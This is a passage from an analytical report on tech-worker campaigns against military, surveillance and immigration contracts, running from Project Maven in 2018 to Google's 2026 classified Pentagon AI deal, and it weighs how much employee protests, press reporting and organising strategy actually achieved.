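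McAlevey checked the results with "structure tests", which are small collective actions that show how many people will take part. In her example, organisers at a hospital with 1,000 nurses aim to get 950 of them to sign a short petition by hand, which the nurses know their managers will see. The first attempt may take seven weeks. The organisers find out which wards are missing, work out whether they chose the wrong leaders there, and repeat the exercise until the nurses can do it in three days.

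Before a strike, she wanted at least 90 per cent of the nurses to vote and at least 90 per cent of those to vote yes, which means at least 810 supporters out of 1,000. A 98 per cent yes vote on a turnout of 35 per cent would represent only 343. The Los Angeles teachers who went on strike in 2019 had spent three years preparing and run eight structure tests.

Building a supermajority is much too slow for some decisions about AI. OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement only a day after the employees' letter supporting Anthropic, which left no time to build one. House and Gray report a similar objection from McAlevey's critics on the left, who think that unions waiting for a supermajority miss moments when a committed minority could win. Cautious union officials can also use the threshold as an excuse to block a strike that most members want. Other critics point to the cost of the paid staff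 her method needs.

McAlevey replied that premature action by a few militants can jeopardise the larger campaign. Her method seems better suited to building an organisation ready for the next contract than to stopping a contract that executives are about to sign.

A few workers can sometimes have as much leverage as many if they control something the employer can't do without. Boag and colleagues describe McAlevey's example of a pork factory where the workers who unloaded live hogs could stop the whole production line and block the motorway with waiting lorries. The nearest equivalent they found in technology was nine Google engineers who refused in 2018 to build a security feature that the company needed for military contracts. But the feature was reportedly not very difficult to build, and Google could have given the work to someone else. At an AI company, workers with this kind of leverage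 would have to be people with rare knowledge, such as the few who can keep a large training run from failing.

### What tech workers have tried

Most recorded protests have been much milder than a strike. Boag and colleagues studied Collective Action in Tech, a public archive of news reports about workers' protests, using the 139 entries up to 2021 that its creators had tagged as concerning ethics. Some entries described more than one action, so they counted 150 actions in total. They classified these using the political scientist Gene Sharp's list of 198 methods of nonviolent action.

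Letters and petitions made up 73 of the 150 actions. There were 13 assemblies of protest or support, 11 protest strikes, and nine cases in which workers set up alternative institutions such as unions. Boag and colleagues found no strike by a majority of a company's workers. Tech workers have therefore hardly tested majority strikes, the method McAlevey considered most powerful, and we can infer little from the failure of many letters about whether such strikes would work.

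The largest protest they discuss is the Google walkout of November 2018, when more than 20,000 employees left their desks over the company's handling of sexual harassment. In February 2019 Google ended forced arbitration, which had required employees to settle disputes privately instead of going to court. This was a real gain but cost the company far less than giving up military customers would have.

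The archive does not represent the whole workforce well. It relies mainly on the English-language press and has 1.7 white-collar entries for every blue-collar one. Selecting by the ethics tag widens the gap, because about half of the white-collar entries have that tag, compared with fewer than 9 per cent of the blue-collar ones. The 150 actions are therefore mostly protests by office staff. The archive also lists single actions, often without recording how many people took part, so it can't show what share of campaigns succeeded.

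It is also unclear how much a strike by engineers would hurt their employer. Belfield thought the need for constant maintenance made employers vulnerable. Boag and colleagues point out that a delivery service stops when its drivers strike, whereas software can run for some time without anyone fixing bugs or adding features. They are probably right about most software. But a leading AI laboratory may be only a few months ahead of its rivals, so a strike that delayed its next model by several weeks could be expensive even if its existing products kept running.

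### What organisers report

For *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), Cella Sum and three colleagues interviewed 44 US tech worker-organisers from 28 workplaces, including engineers, customer support staff, logistics workers and union employees. Most wanted better pay, protection from layoffs or fairer treatment by managers, and many also wanted a say in what their companies built. One data worker, who feared that data they had labelled had helped to train AI-based weapons, said, "Nobody asked me if it was okay."

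The organisers had won higher salaries, better healthcare, more job security and limits on intrusive monitoring, but Sum and colleagues list no cancelled AI contract among the gains. Several organisers valued what they had learned at least as much as what they had won. One engineer shared McAlevey's view that the real work of building a union is talking to colleagues one at a time and understanding them, and said that software engineers don't learn this on the job.

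Employers had many ways to weaken a campaign. One company shut down its internal messaging for several weeks after learning of union activity. Another offered every employee money to leave, and so many accepted that the union dissolved. At a start-up, investors withdrew funding when the campaign became public, and managers told staff that a vote for the union might put the company out of business. Some workers on H-1B visas, which tie a foreign worker's right to stay in the country to their job, avoided supporting a union openly because they feared deportation.

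Sum and colleagues' recruitment messages were most likely to reach people who already thought of themselves as tech workers and organisers, so the interviews don't show how common such views are. Three of the four researchers had also been heavily involved in union campaigns. The study is more useful for understanding how campaigns succeed or fail than for estimating how many employees would join one.

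Protests over ethics may help to create unions even when they fail to stop a contract. Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, found that when tech workers took part in social activism, labour activism over matters such as pay became more likely at the same company six months to a year later. They argue that the first protest creates solidarity among participants and conflict with management, and that both lead to further organising. The order of events doesn't prove that activism was the cause, because managers who provoke one kind of protest may also provoke the other. But the finding gives some support to McAlevey's critics, since a small group that acts too early to win may still recruit the people it needs later.

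The union drive at Google DeepMind fits this pattern. According to Steinhorn, it was driven largely by anger over the Israeli military's use of the company's technology. The organisers hope that more than half of the 1,200 staff in London will vote and that most of those will vote yes. If they only just achieve both, they will have just over 300 yes votes, or about a quarter of the London staff. McAlevey would have wanted 972 yes votes before calling a strike.

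## Employee campaigns against AI contracts, 2016 to 2020

The organisers at Google DeepMind object to one of their employer's customers, as workers at the camera company Polaroid did in 1970. Caroline Hunter, a chemist there, and her colleague Ken Williams learned that South Africa was using Polaroid instant photographs in the passbooks that controlled where Black people could live and work. They founded the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers' Movement, demanded that the company leave South Africa and called for a boycott of its products.

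Polaroid fired Hunter in 1971. It also promised to stop selling to the South African government and pressed its local distributor to pay Black staff better. In 1977 the press revealed that the distributor had secretly continued supplying the government, and Polaroid ended its business in the country. The campaigners had won their main demand, but South Africa kept its pass laws until 1986.

In the Never Again pledge of December 2016, 2,843 American tech workers promised to resist building databases that would let the government target people by religion or national origin. Donald Trump had said during his election campaign that he would "certainly implement" a database of Muslims in the United States, but no company had yet agreed to build it. Twitter was the only large technology firm to have publicly opposed a registry before the pledge, according to Boag and colleagues, and nine others,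 including Google, Apple and Microsoft, made similar commitments afterwards.

Boag and colleagues count the campaign as a success, on the evidence that the Trump administration never built the registry after the pledge. In the same month as the pledge, the outgoing Obama administration scrapped the rules behind an older registration scheme that Trump's advisers had talked of reviving, which also made a registry harder to start. The case that the pledge worked would be much stronger if officials had approached suppliers and been refused.

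### How Google left Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone footage with AI. Its chief, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, first wanted to work with DeepMind and then with Google Brain, another Google research group, but made no headway with either. He settled for Google's cloud business, which was looking for customers. The journalist Katrina Manson, who has written a history of the project, said in an interview for *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that Google had to write the algorithms that recognised objects in the video and build a digital map to display them, "a kind of Google Earth for war".

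Google won the 18-month contract in September 2017 and tried to hide its role by working through another contractor, ECS Federal, according to The Intercept (2018). Most staff outside the cloud business knew nothing about it until February 2018. Engineer Liz Fong-Jones then drew attention to the project in an internal blog post, according to the AI Now Institute, and reporters revealed it to the public in March.

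Early in 2018, nine Google engineers refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that would keep a customer's data on hardware physically separate from everyone else's. Amazon and Microsoft already offered this to the government, so the refusal threatened Google's future military business more than it threatened Maven. Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reports that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, said the company would postpone the feature, while another source said the engineers had only reduced its scope. Colleagues called the engineers the "Group of Nine", and current and former employees told Bloomberg that the group's refusal helped set off the larger protests.

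In April more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai which said that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract and publish a policy against ever building warfare technology. More than 4,000 employees eventually signed, roughly 5 per cent of full-time staff. Campaigns in those years could sometimes win with 1 to 3 per cent, though Jane McAlevey would have wanted a majority.

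Managers defended the contract for about three months. They held debates with speakers on both sides, and said the software only flagged images for people to review and could save lives. According to Gizmodo (2018), Google also argued that it was supplying open-source software, which the military could use without its help. Academics who opposed the project replied, in ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, that Google was supplying engineering expertise as well. (ICRAC is the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers worried about autonomous weapons.) Google's argument was weak, because the Pentagon would have had no reason to pay for the company's engineers if they added nothing.

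By mid-May about a dozen employees were resigning, the first known mass resignation at Google over a business decision. On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told her staff that Google would not renew the contract. The company would finish its existing work, which ran until March 2019, and it did not rule out other military AI. The following week it published its AI Principles, which included a pledge on weapons that it later dropped.

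### Pressure from inside and outside

The blog post, the engineers' refusal, the letter and the resignations came from inside the company. The press, academics and the Tech Workers Coalition, a group of activists from across the industry, added pressure from outside. The coalition started its own petition in April. The academics joined late, and their letter had nearly 300 signatures on 15 May, about six weeks after the employees' letter, according to The Register's *Boffins urge Google to drop military contract after employees resign* (2018). It had more than 700 by the time of Greene's announcement and 1,179 by 25 June. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Terry Winograd, who had supervised the doctoral work of Google's co-founder Larry Page. Google recruited from the signatories' departments, so their disapproval may have mattered more than the number of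 signatures.

Journalists probably mattered more, because they gave employees information that managers had kept from them. Greene had told staff that Maven was worth only $9 million. The day before her announcement, The Intercept revealed that Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Bloomberg News later saw an email in which Greene admitted that the $9 million figure was wrong. She wrote that she had put off correcting it because the correction would leak and start another "press cycle".

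The email shows how hard it is to separate pressure from employees from pressure from bad publicity. Employees gave reporters information, the reports angered more employees, and managers who worried about leaks said less, which damaged trust further. Greene told staff that Google would not choose to take on Maven now because the backlash had been "terrible for the company", according to Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018), which relays reporting by Gizmodo. "Backlash" could refer to either kind of pressure. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) wrote in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* that the company hoped to head off a rebellion by its staff.

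A dozen resignations would have cost Google far less than $250 million a year, so its managers must have feared that the revolt would spread.

### Dragonfly

In August 2018, two months after Greene's announcement, the press revealed that Google was secretly developing Dragonfly, a search engine for China that would block results the government disliked. About 1,400 employees signed a letter asking for more openness and a say in ethical reviews. Two of them warned in an email, quoted by Belfield, that opposing one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". They wanted a permanent check on such projects, which the Maven campaign had not secured.

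Pichai argued that a censored Google could still answer well over 99 per cent of searches, and that people in China would get better information on subjects such as cancer treatment. His critics were more worried about political searches and about the state tracing them to individuals. In November, Google employees published a letter demanding that the company cancel the project, with support from Amnesty International. An engineer also called for a walkout and raised a $200,000 strike fund within hours, according to Boing Boing.

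Google's privacy and security staff also complained that Dragonfly had bypassed them. In December the press reported that, after the privacy team objected, Google had closed a source of Chinese search data that the project's engineers relied on. A Google executive told a Senate committee in July 2019 that the company had terminated the project.

Boing Boing reported claims from people inside Google that the employ​ees' revolt had killed Dragonfly. They may be right, but politicians from both parties, including Vice President Mike Pence, had also attacked the project. Google also needed Beijing's permission, and it is unclear whether Beijing would have given it. Staff were in a stronger position than over Maven in one respect, because China's government had not asked for Dragonfly and so no customer was waiting to hire another firm. But people in China kept using Baidu and other censored search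 engines.

### The contracts that companies kept

In June 2018, while the Trump administration was separating migrant children from their parents at the Mexican border, workers at several companies began to protest against their employers' contracts with the immigration agencies. More than 650 employees of Salesforce, which sells business software, asked its chief executive, Marc Benioff, to reconsider a contract with Customs and Border Protection. Benioff said the agency did not use the software to separate families. Salesforce kept the contract and later set up an Office of Ethical and Humane Use.

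A few days before the Salesforce letter, after a public outcry, Trump had ended, at least officially, the family separation policy that provoked the protests, but the company kept its contract.

In 2019 GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software code, renewed a contract worth about $200,000 with Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Employees signed a letter against it and a few resigned, but the chief executive, Nat Friedman, kept the contract and promised $500,000 to charities that helped immigrants. GitHub could clearly have afforded to lose the sale. Friedman argued that a company selling general-purpose tools should not ask what its customers make with them, just as Microsoft doesn't ask what people write in Word. If GitHub had dropped one agency on moral grounds, staff could have asked it to judge every other customer. The agency could also have managed its code with free software.

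At Microsoft, the dispute was over HoloLens, a headset that overlays digital images on the wearer's view. In November 2018 the US Army hired the company to adapt the headset for combat, with the stated aim of making soldiers more lethal. The 290 employees who signed a letter in February 2019 objected that Microsoft had turned a product for architects and surgeons into a weapon. They asked it to cancel the contract, stop developing weapons and let an independent board enforce its ethics policy. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that people in democracies had elected to protect their freedom.

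Microsoft had announced before the protest that it would keep selling to the military and that staff with objections could ask to move to other work. This offer addressed individual employees' moral objections but did not change the contract. Google's managers had hidden Maven and misstated its value, in a company that encouraged staff to challenge decisions. Much of Google employees' anger was about this breach of trust, and the Microsoft organisers could not draw on a similar grievance to the same extent. A far smaller share of the workforce also supported them.

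In 2021 the army agreed to buy headsets worth up to $22 billion over ten years. Soldiers who tested them complained of headaches and nausea, Congress held back funds, and in 2025 the weapons company Anduril took over the programme. The headset's faults delayed the programme far more visibly than the employees' letter did.

### The Google walkout and its organisers

The Google walkout of November 2018 concerned sexual harassment, but it drew on people who had already organised over military work. Meredith Whittaker, one of its leaders, had opposed Maven. The organisers planned it in about a week, and contractors joined full-time employees in offices around the world. The movement had mostly circulated letters until then. Through the walkout, organisers learned which offices could turn people out and met colleagues who cared about harassment but had never signed a letter about drones. They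 also asked for an employee representative on the board, a demand that could apply to any later dispute.

Several employees who had taken part in protests left Google or were fired in 2019. In April, Whittaker and another protest leader, Claire Stapleton, said that managers had demoted or reassigned them in retaliation. Google denied this, and both women left that summer. In November the company fired four employees who had been active in protests, saying they had broken its data security rules. In December 2020 the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces labour law, issued a complaint accusing Google of interfering with employees' right to organise. Court documents later revealed that between 2018 and 2020 the company had run Project Vivian, a programme to persuade staff to oppose unions.

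Google also made organising harder for those who remained. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Manson told The Wire China that technology companies began to put government work in separate divisions and hire military veterans to do it. Staff in those divisions are less likely to refuse an assignment, and employees elsewhere who object to the work are not assigned to it.

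Some activists responded by forming a more permanent organisation, the Alphabet Workers Union, named after Google's parent company. They announced it in January 2021 with just over 400 members. That was about a tenth of the number who had signed the Maven letter, but union members pay dues and commit to more than one campaign.

### Who took over Maven

Google's algorithms stayed in Project Maven after Google left. They supported US operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and another company then maintained them, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book. Apple bought that company, a start-up called Xnor.ai, in early 2020 and stopped its work for Maven. So the algorithms seem to have gone out of use because of this purchase, more than a year after the protesters won.

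By then the Pentagon had other suppliers. Microsoft took on $30 million of Maven-related work in 2019 and Amazon took on $20 million in 2020, according to Data Center Dynamics. Cukor also needed someone to build the map that Google had never delivered, so he flew to see Palantir, a data analysis company he had worked with in Afghanistan. Palantir was reluctant to make what it saw as just a display, but over six months it developed the pilot that became Maven Smart System. Poulson, in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, questions the common claim that Palantir "took over" Maven, because public records do not make clear what Amazon and Microsoft still do for the project.

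Maven is now much larger than anything the Google employees protested against. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026.

It is much harder to tell whether the protest delayed this. Robert Work, the former deputy defence secretary who had started Maven, said he was "alarmed" by Google's decision, according to Engadget (2018). But Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the project's director, said in 2019 that Google had given his team products they were "very pleased with". In FedScoop's *Google's departure from Project Maven*, he sounded almost relieved that the dispute had come then rather than on the verge of a war.

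Maven also had many problems unrelated to Google. The first troops to receive the software, in Somalia, found it so distracting that they disconnected it. Algorithms trained on desert footage fell to 30 per cent accuracy or less in the Philippines, and those that the US first used to help Ukraine failed to recognise tanks in snow. The Pentagon's regional command for Asia and the Pacific resisted the system for years. Losing Google probably delayed work on the project's map by some months, since Cukor had to find a new supplier and persuade it to take the job. But he came to regard Palantir as the best company for the work, so the change may have helped him in the end.

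### Withdrawal, capability and harm

Accounts of these campaigns often do not distinguish between a firm withdrawing, the system never being built, and people escaping harm, although each result needs its own evidence.

A campaign made a firm withdraw if the firm stopped work it would otherwise have continued. The best evidence is a contract that ended despite internal plans to extend it. Such evidence exists for Maven, a contract that Google had expected to grow enormously but let lapse. The executive in charge blamed the backlash. In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson notes that Google "didn't exactly drop out" and only declined to renew. Dragonfly also ended, but we would need Google's internal records to know whether it would have launched without the protests.

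To show that nobody built the system, we would need to follow the customer and all its likely suppliers for several years. Maven was built, so it doesn't meet this standard. To show that the protest delayed it, we would need the Pentagon's schedule from before June 2018, the dates when each part came into use, and some way to separate the effects of Google's exit from those of the technical failures. Kraus notes that the project's budget is classified and that the Pentagon has exempted it from freedom of information requests for years, so outsiders can't make the comparison.

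The effect on harm is the hardest of the three to establish, because even a successful delay might have made things worse. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul, carried out without Maven, killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team wrote that the victims would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the technology. He had an obvious interest in believing this. He would also need to show that the software would have been ready, recognised the civilians and changed the decision to fire. More than half of Maven's early detections were wrong.

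After Google's exit, a Pentagon technology recruiter made a related argument to the Center for Public Integrity. He said the military would go ahead anyway, and less capable engineers would build a worse product that might put soldiers in danger. His warning deserves some weight, but he assumes officers would use a poor system as readily as a good one, and the troops in Somalia did not. Better software has its own danger, because it lets commanders strike many more targets. If a system halves civilian deaths per strike but the military carries out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need records of how officers chose each target, how long they spent checking it and whom the strike killed.

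## Employee campaigns against military and immigration contracts since 2021

Google and Amazon employees who opposed military work next faced a contract that was much harder to leave than Project Maven. In 2021 the two companies won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to build data centres in Israel and supply cloud computing to its government. The terms barred both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026).

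An Israeli finance ministry lawyer told reporters in 2021 that the terms of the Nimbus contract would stop Google or Amazon from withdrawing under pressure from boycotts. Google had left Maven by declining to renew an 18-month contract, but Nimbus runs for at least seven years, so its opponents were asking Google to break a contract.

### The sit-ins at Google

In October 2021, more than 90 Google employees and 300 at Amazon published an anonymous letter asking their employers to pull out of the Nimbus contract. Staff and outside activists then formed No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign to end the contract.

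The campaigners and Google disagreed about the military role of Google's work for Israel. One worker quoted in Novara Media's *Google AI Workers in UK Vote to Unionise* said that "our technology helped the IDF", the Israeli military. Google has said its work is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads" connected with weapons or intelligence. Breese notes that leaked training materials from 2022 listed face detection, object tracking and "sentiment analysis" among the tools open to Israeli ministries, including defence. The materials don't show which of these tools, if any, the defence ministry used. In 2024 the New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence officers had used Google Photos to help identify people in Gaza, but using Google Photos doesn't require a government contract.

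On 16 April 2024 the campaign's supporters occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, including the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and about 50 in all, saying they had obstructed colleagues and taken over work spaces. Organisers said some of those fired had only watched the protest. Some of the fired workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board. Sundar Pichai told staff that the office was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

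Google could fire fifty people much more easily than the 20,000 who walked out in 2018, and the occupation gave it grounds to do so that a letter would not have. TIME reported that nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter in 2024 asking Google to drop its military contracts, which they said broke its own AI rules. Google removed its ban on weapons work in February 2025.

In October 2025 the Guardian and two publications based in Israel, +972 Magazine and Local Call, revealed more terms of the Nimbus contract. If a foreign court ordered Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and keep the order secret, the company was to alert Israel by paying it a sum that encoded the foreign country's telephone prefix. An order from Italy, whose prefix is 39, would mean a payment of 3,900 shekels. Both companies denied evading any legal duty.

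The reports also described a term that stopped the suppliers from restricting Israel's access even if Israel broke their standard conditions of use. Google says Israeli ministries agree to follow its usage policy, but that agreement has little force if Google has promised not to cut them off for breaking it.

### No Azure for Apartheid

Microsoft had also bid for Nimbus. According to the same investigation, it lost partly because it refused some of Israel's demands. It sold cloud services to the Israeli military under other contracts, which proved easier to cut back.

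No Azure for Apartheid, named after Microsoft's cloud platform, began organising in 2024. That October Microsoft fired two of its organisers after they held a vigil at the company's headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza. In April 2025 two engineers interrupted Microsoft's fiftieth-anniversary events, and both lost their jobs. A third engineer lost his job in May after interrupting a speech by Satya Nadella.

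The same month, Microsoft said a review by its own staff and an outside firm had found no evidence that Israel had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Sources in the unit said officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes. Nine days later Microsoft announced a new investigation by an outside law firm. Protesters set up a camp at the company's headquarters, and on 26 August seven people, two of them employees, occupied the office of Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Microsoft fired those two employees and two others who had joined the camp.

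On 25 September Smith told staff that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the investigation had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account. He thanked the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft could not see without breaking its privacy promises to customers.

The order of events suggests that the press mattered more than the protests. More than a year of vigils, interruptions and petitions had led to a review that cleared the company, but Microsoft acted seven weeks after the article. The reporters also named a customer doing something Microsoft's terms already prohibited, which the campaign had not done. Smith could enforce an existing rule against mass surveillance of civilians without conceding that protesters should choose the company's customers.

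Employees may still have contributed. The reporters relied on leaked company documents and on sources inside Microsoft, although those people may have had no part in the campaign. The protests also made it harder for Microsoft to wait for the story to fade. Measuring that effect would require a similar exposé at a company whose staff stayed quiet.

By September Unit 8200 had already moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers, and the Guardian's sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's. Microsoft kept its other work for the Israeli military, including cybersecurity. The campaign and the reporters had made Microsoft end one use of its services, but the army still had the recordings.

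### From immigration raids to the Pentagon

In January 2026, officers of the US Department of Homeland Security shot and killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis during an immigration crackdown. Hundreds of employees at Google and other technology companies signed letters asking their employers to end work for the immigration agencies. Google replied that the agencies were merely using commercially available cloud services, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). GitHub's chief executive gave much the same answer in 2019.

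Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thought the answer missed the point, since staff objected to Google serving the agencies at all. He wrote that Google had already ignored a large petition on the subject. Microsoft and Amazon had bigger contracts with the department, so it would still have had suppliers even if Google had withdrawn completely.

The dispute over Anthropic's two exceptions began to overtake the immigration campaign in February. Employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked both companies to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human oversight. By March it had nearly 900 signatures, about 800 of them from Google. The signatories thought the Pentagon was exploiting each company's fear that another would give in, and they wanted staff at rival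 companies to show one another where they stood.

This was a sensible answer to the problem of replacement suppliers, but OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement a day after the letter appeared. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics team, resigned in early March. According to Michigan Public (2026), she accepted that AI had a role in national security but wrote that the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons "deserved more deliberation than they got".

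On 9 March employees of Google and OpenAI filed an amicus brief (advice to a court from outsiders) supporting Anthropic's lawsuits. They wrote as experts from competing laboratories who thought Anthropic's concerns were legitimate. Eighteen signatories came from Google DeepMind, and Turner says he recruited eight of them. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models, also signed. Google itself did not file a brief, although Microsoft did.

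Turner quotes a New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were already reluctant to rely on Google because it had left Maven. The employees' signatures on the brief added to their worry that the company might withdraw again. The 2018 protest was therefore still making Google a less attractive supplier eight years later. It may also have given Google's managers a reason to accept loose terms, since they had to persuade a doubtful customer.

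### Google's "any lawful" deal

On 27 April 2026, more than 580 Google employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes" (Bloomberg, *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026). The Next Web reported that the signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. About a third of the signatories asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation.

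The employees' main argument was that Google cannot see what officers ask its models or what they do with the answers, because the Pentagon's classified networks are air-gapped. In 2018, nine engineers refused to build an air gap for government customers. By 2026, Google could sell to those customers, and the air gap prevented employees from checking any promise about how the military used their work.

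News that Google had signed came out that night. Its contract allows "any lawful government purpose". It says the models are "not intended for", and should not be used for, mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons that lack proper human supervision. Lawyers told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI added that if Google's safety filters blocked a lawful use, Google would have to adjust them. OpenAI had kept control of its own filters, but it published only part of its contract, so the comparison is uncertain.

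Google did not announce the deal to its staff. It sent a memo saying it "proudly" works with the US military, and another about responsible AI that did not mention the contract. One Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues still did not know about the deal or the letter, which had about 1,000 signatures by early May. Later that week the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with Google and six other companies, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). Staff at Google DeepMind in Britain asked for union recognition a few days later.

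### Alex Turner's proposal

Turner had thought from the start that a petition would fail. He believed that Google could replace 100 ordinary research engineers but not a handful of its best-known ones, and that Dean alone might change Pichai's mind by threatening to leave. Dean, Demis Hassabis and Google DeepMind itself had all signed a pledge in 2018 not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

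Turner planned for a coalition of one, rather than the hundreds of supporters Jane McAlevey would have looked for, because managers could break up a larger group by offering its senior members retention bonuses. He still collected about 250 signatures on a private petition to Dean, so that Dean would know colleagues supported him. Several senior employees also signalled that they would back him if he confronted Pichai.

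Turner expected Pichai to answer any threat with vague promises, so he wrote 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules for Dean to demand. His draft prohibited AI profiling of people not specifically identified for investigation, and targeting without human control, but allowed uses such as missile defence. The chief scientist would choose a seven-member review body to advise on contracts. Google Cloud would get two seats, and the body could delay a deal by at most ten days.

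Google's leaders could overrule this body, but a yearly report to all AI staff would reveal that they had. They could dissolve it only after giving notice and disclosing any breaches it had found. Turner did not want Google to weaken the body as quietly as it had weakened its 2018 principles. An expert in military law told him the draft was "actually pretty good".

Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. They passed him to junior colleagues, who liked the draft but said an answer would take months. Google signed less than four weeks later. Turner writes that senior managers had assured him throughout March that Google would never accept such terms.

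Turner left on 9 June without another job. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he concludes that society cannot rely on principled people standing firm and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws. Dean had also left the company by early August, but he has not publicly linked his departure to the Pentagon.

Turner's account is unusually detailed but gives only one side. He infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to resign. But Dean might have made the threat and failed, or argued his case in private and lost. Turner also accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, so success would have meant Google giving up the deal. His theory that one star can stop a contract remains untested, since nobody knows of a star who has tried.

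He also credits Google with withdrawing from bidding on a Pentagon drone contract after an ethics review, which shows that its internal process can still stop some projects. Hassabis has said that Google's principles have not changed. He told staff that the company must work with governments so that democratic values prevail, and that it asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Turner replies that Google can't weigh the harms of uses it has agreed not to see. That seems right for a general licence on an isolated network, and it explains how Google could turn down the drone project but sign the larger deal.

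### Sofia Liguori's resignation

Sofia Liguori, who had signed the April letter, worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. She called this "building the nice face of the devil". When she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her team about Nimbus and asked to discuss it at a meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels. She told Breese that the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a policy against "aggressive language".

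Liguori stopped working the day after news of the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October. Biddle reports that she wrote in her resignation letter that racing to deploy AI agents in the present society would be "a net evil". She had first objected to one contract but now also objected to the kind of AI her employer was building, a position close to that of some abolitionists. Two weeks later, Google told its British staff that it would not enforce a contract term barring former employees from criticising the company.

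René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security at Google, had resigned in June. He described himself as a pacifist and complained that "none of this" was being debated inside the company, according to Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026). Turner wrote that summer that Mayrhofer was the only other person he knew of who had left over the deal.

Another Google DeepMind engineer has brought a legal claim in Britain. He leafleted and emailed colleagues, urged them to unionise, and says Google treated him as having resigned when he had not. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal* quotes Google as saying that his account "does not accurately reflect the facts". Google says it would not fire anyone for expressing opinions.

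### Who should decide on lawful military use

Google and the Pentagon have a better argument than employees usually admit in their letters. Voters choose the US government, Congress funds and oversees the armed forces, and courts can stop illegal programmes. Nobody elected Pichai or the 1,000 people who signed the April letter. The signatories were about 0.5% of the workforce at Google's parent company, and some, like Liguori, were not American citizens. An officer who is unsure whether a supplier will approve of the next operation may reasonably choose another.

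On this view, staff who want to ban autonomous weapons should persuade voters and legislators. If engineers may block weapons they consider immoral, other engineers may block aid to an ally for equally sincere reasons. Hassabis adds that democracies could lose to authoritarian states if their best AI companies refuse to help.

The argument works well against letting employees command the army, but less well against letting a company decline a sale, because the government can still buy from someone else, as it did after Anthropic refused. Google already makes such choices, including over the drone contract. An employee who resigns or asks for other work doesn't take any decision away from a government either.

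A programme may also be "lawful" only because Congress has not yet considered it, as with the purchased data that worried Amodei. Voters can't easily punish a government for classified uses they never hear about. Nimbus raises a different problem, because the people of Gaza do not elect the Israeli government. These objections support better laws and more disclosure, but they don't show that Google's staff would make better decisions.

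### Google in 2018 and in 2026

The Maven revolt succeeded in about three months, while the 2026 campaign failed on the day of its largest letter. Many accounts attribute the different outcomes to everything that changed in between.

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified AI deal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract value | $9m, with internal hopes of $250m a year | Undisclosed; a related 2025 contract had a $200m ceiling |
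| Signatures | More than 4,000, about 5 per cent of staff | More than 580 at signing, about 1,000 a week later |
| Refusals of work | Nine engineers refused a task; about a dozen people resigned | Liguori stopped work alone; a few people resigned |
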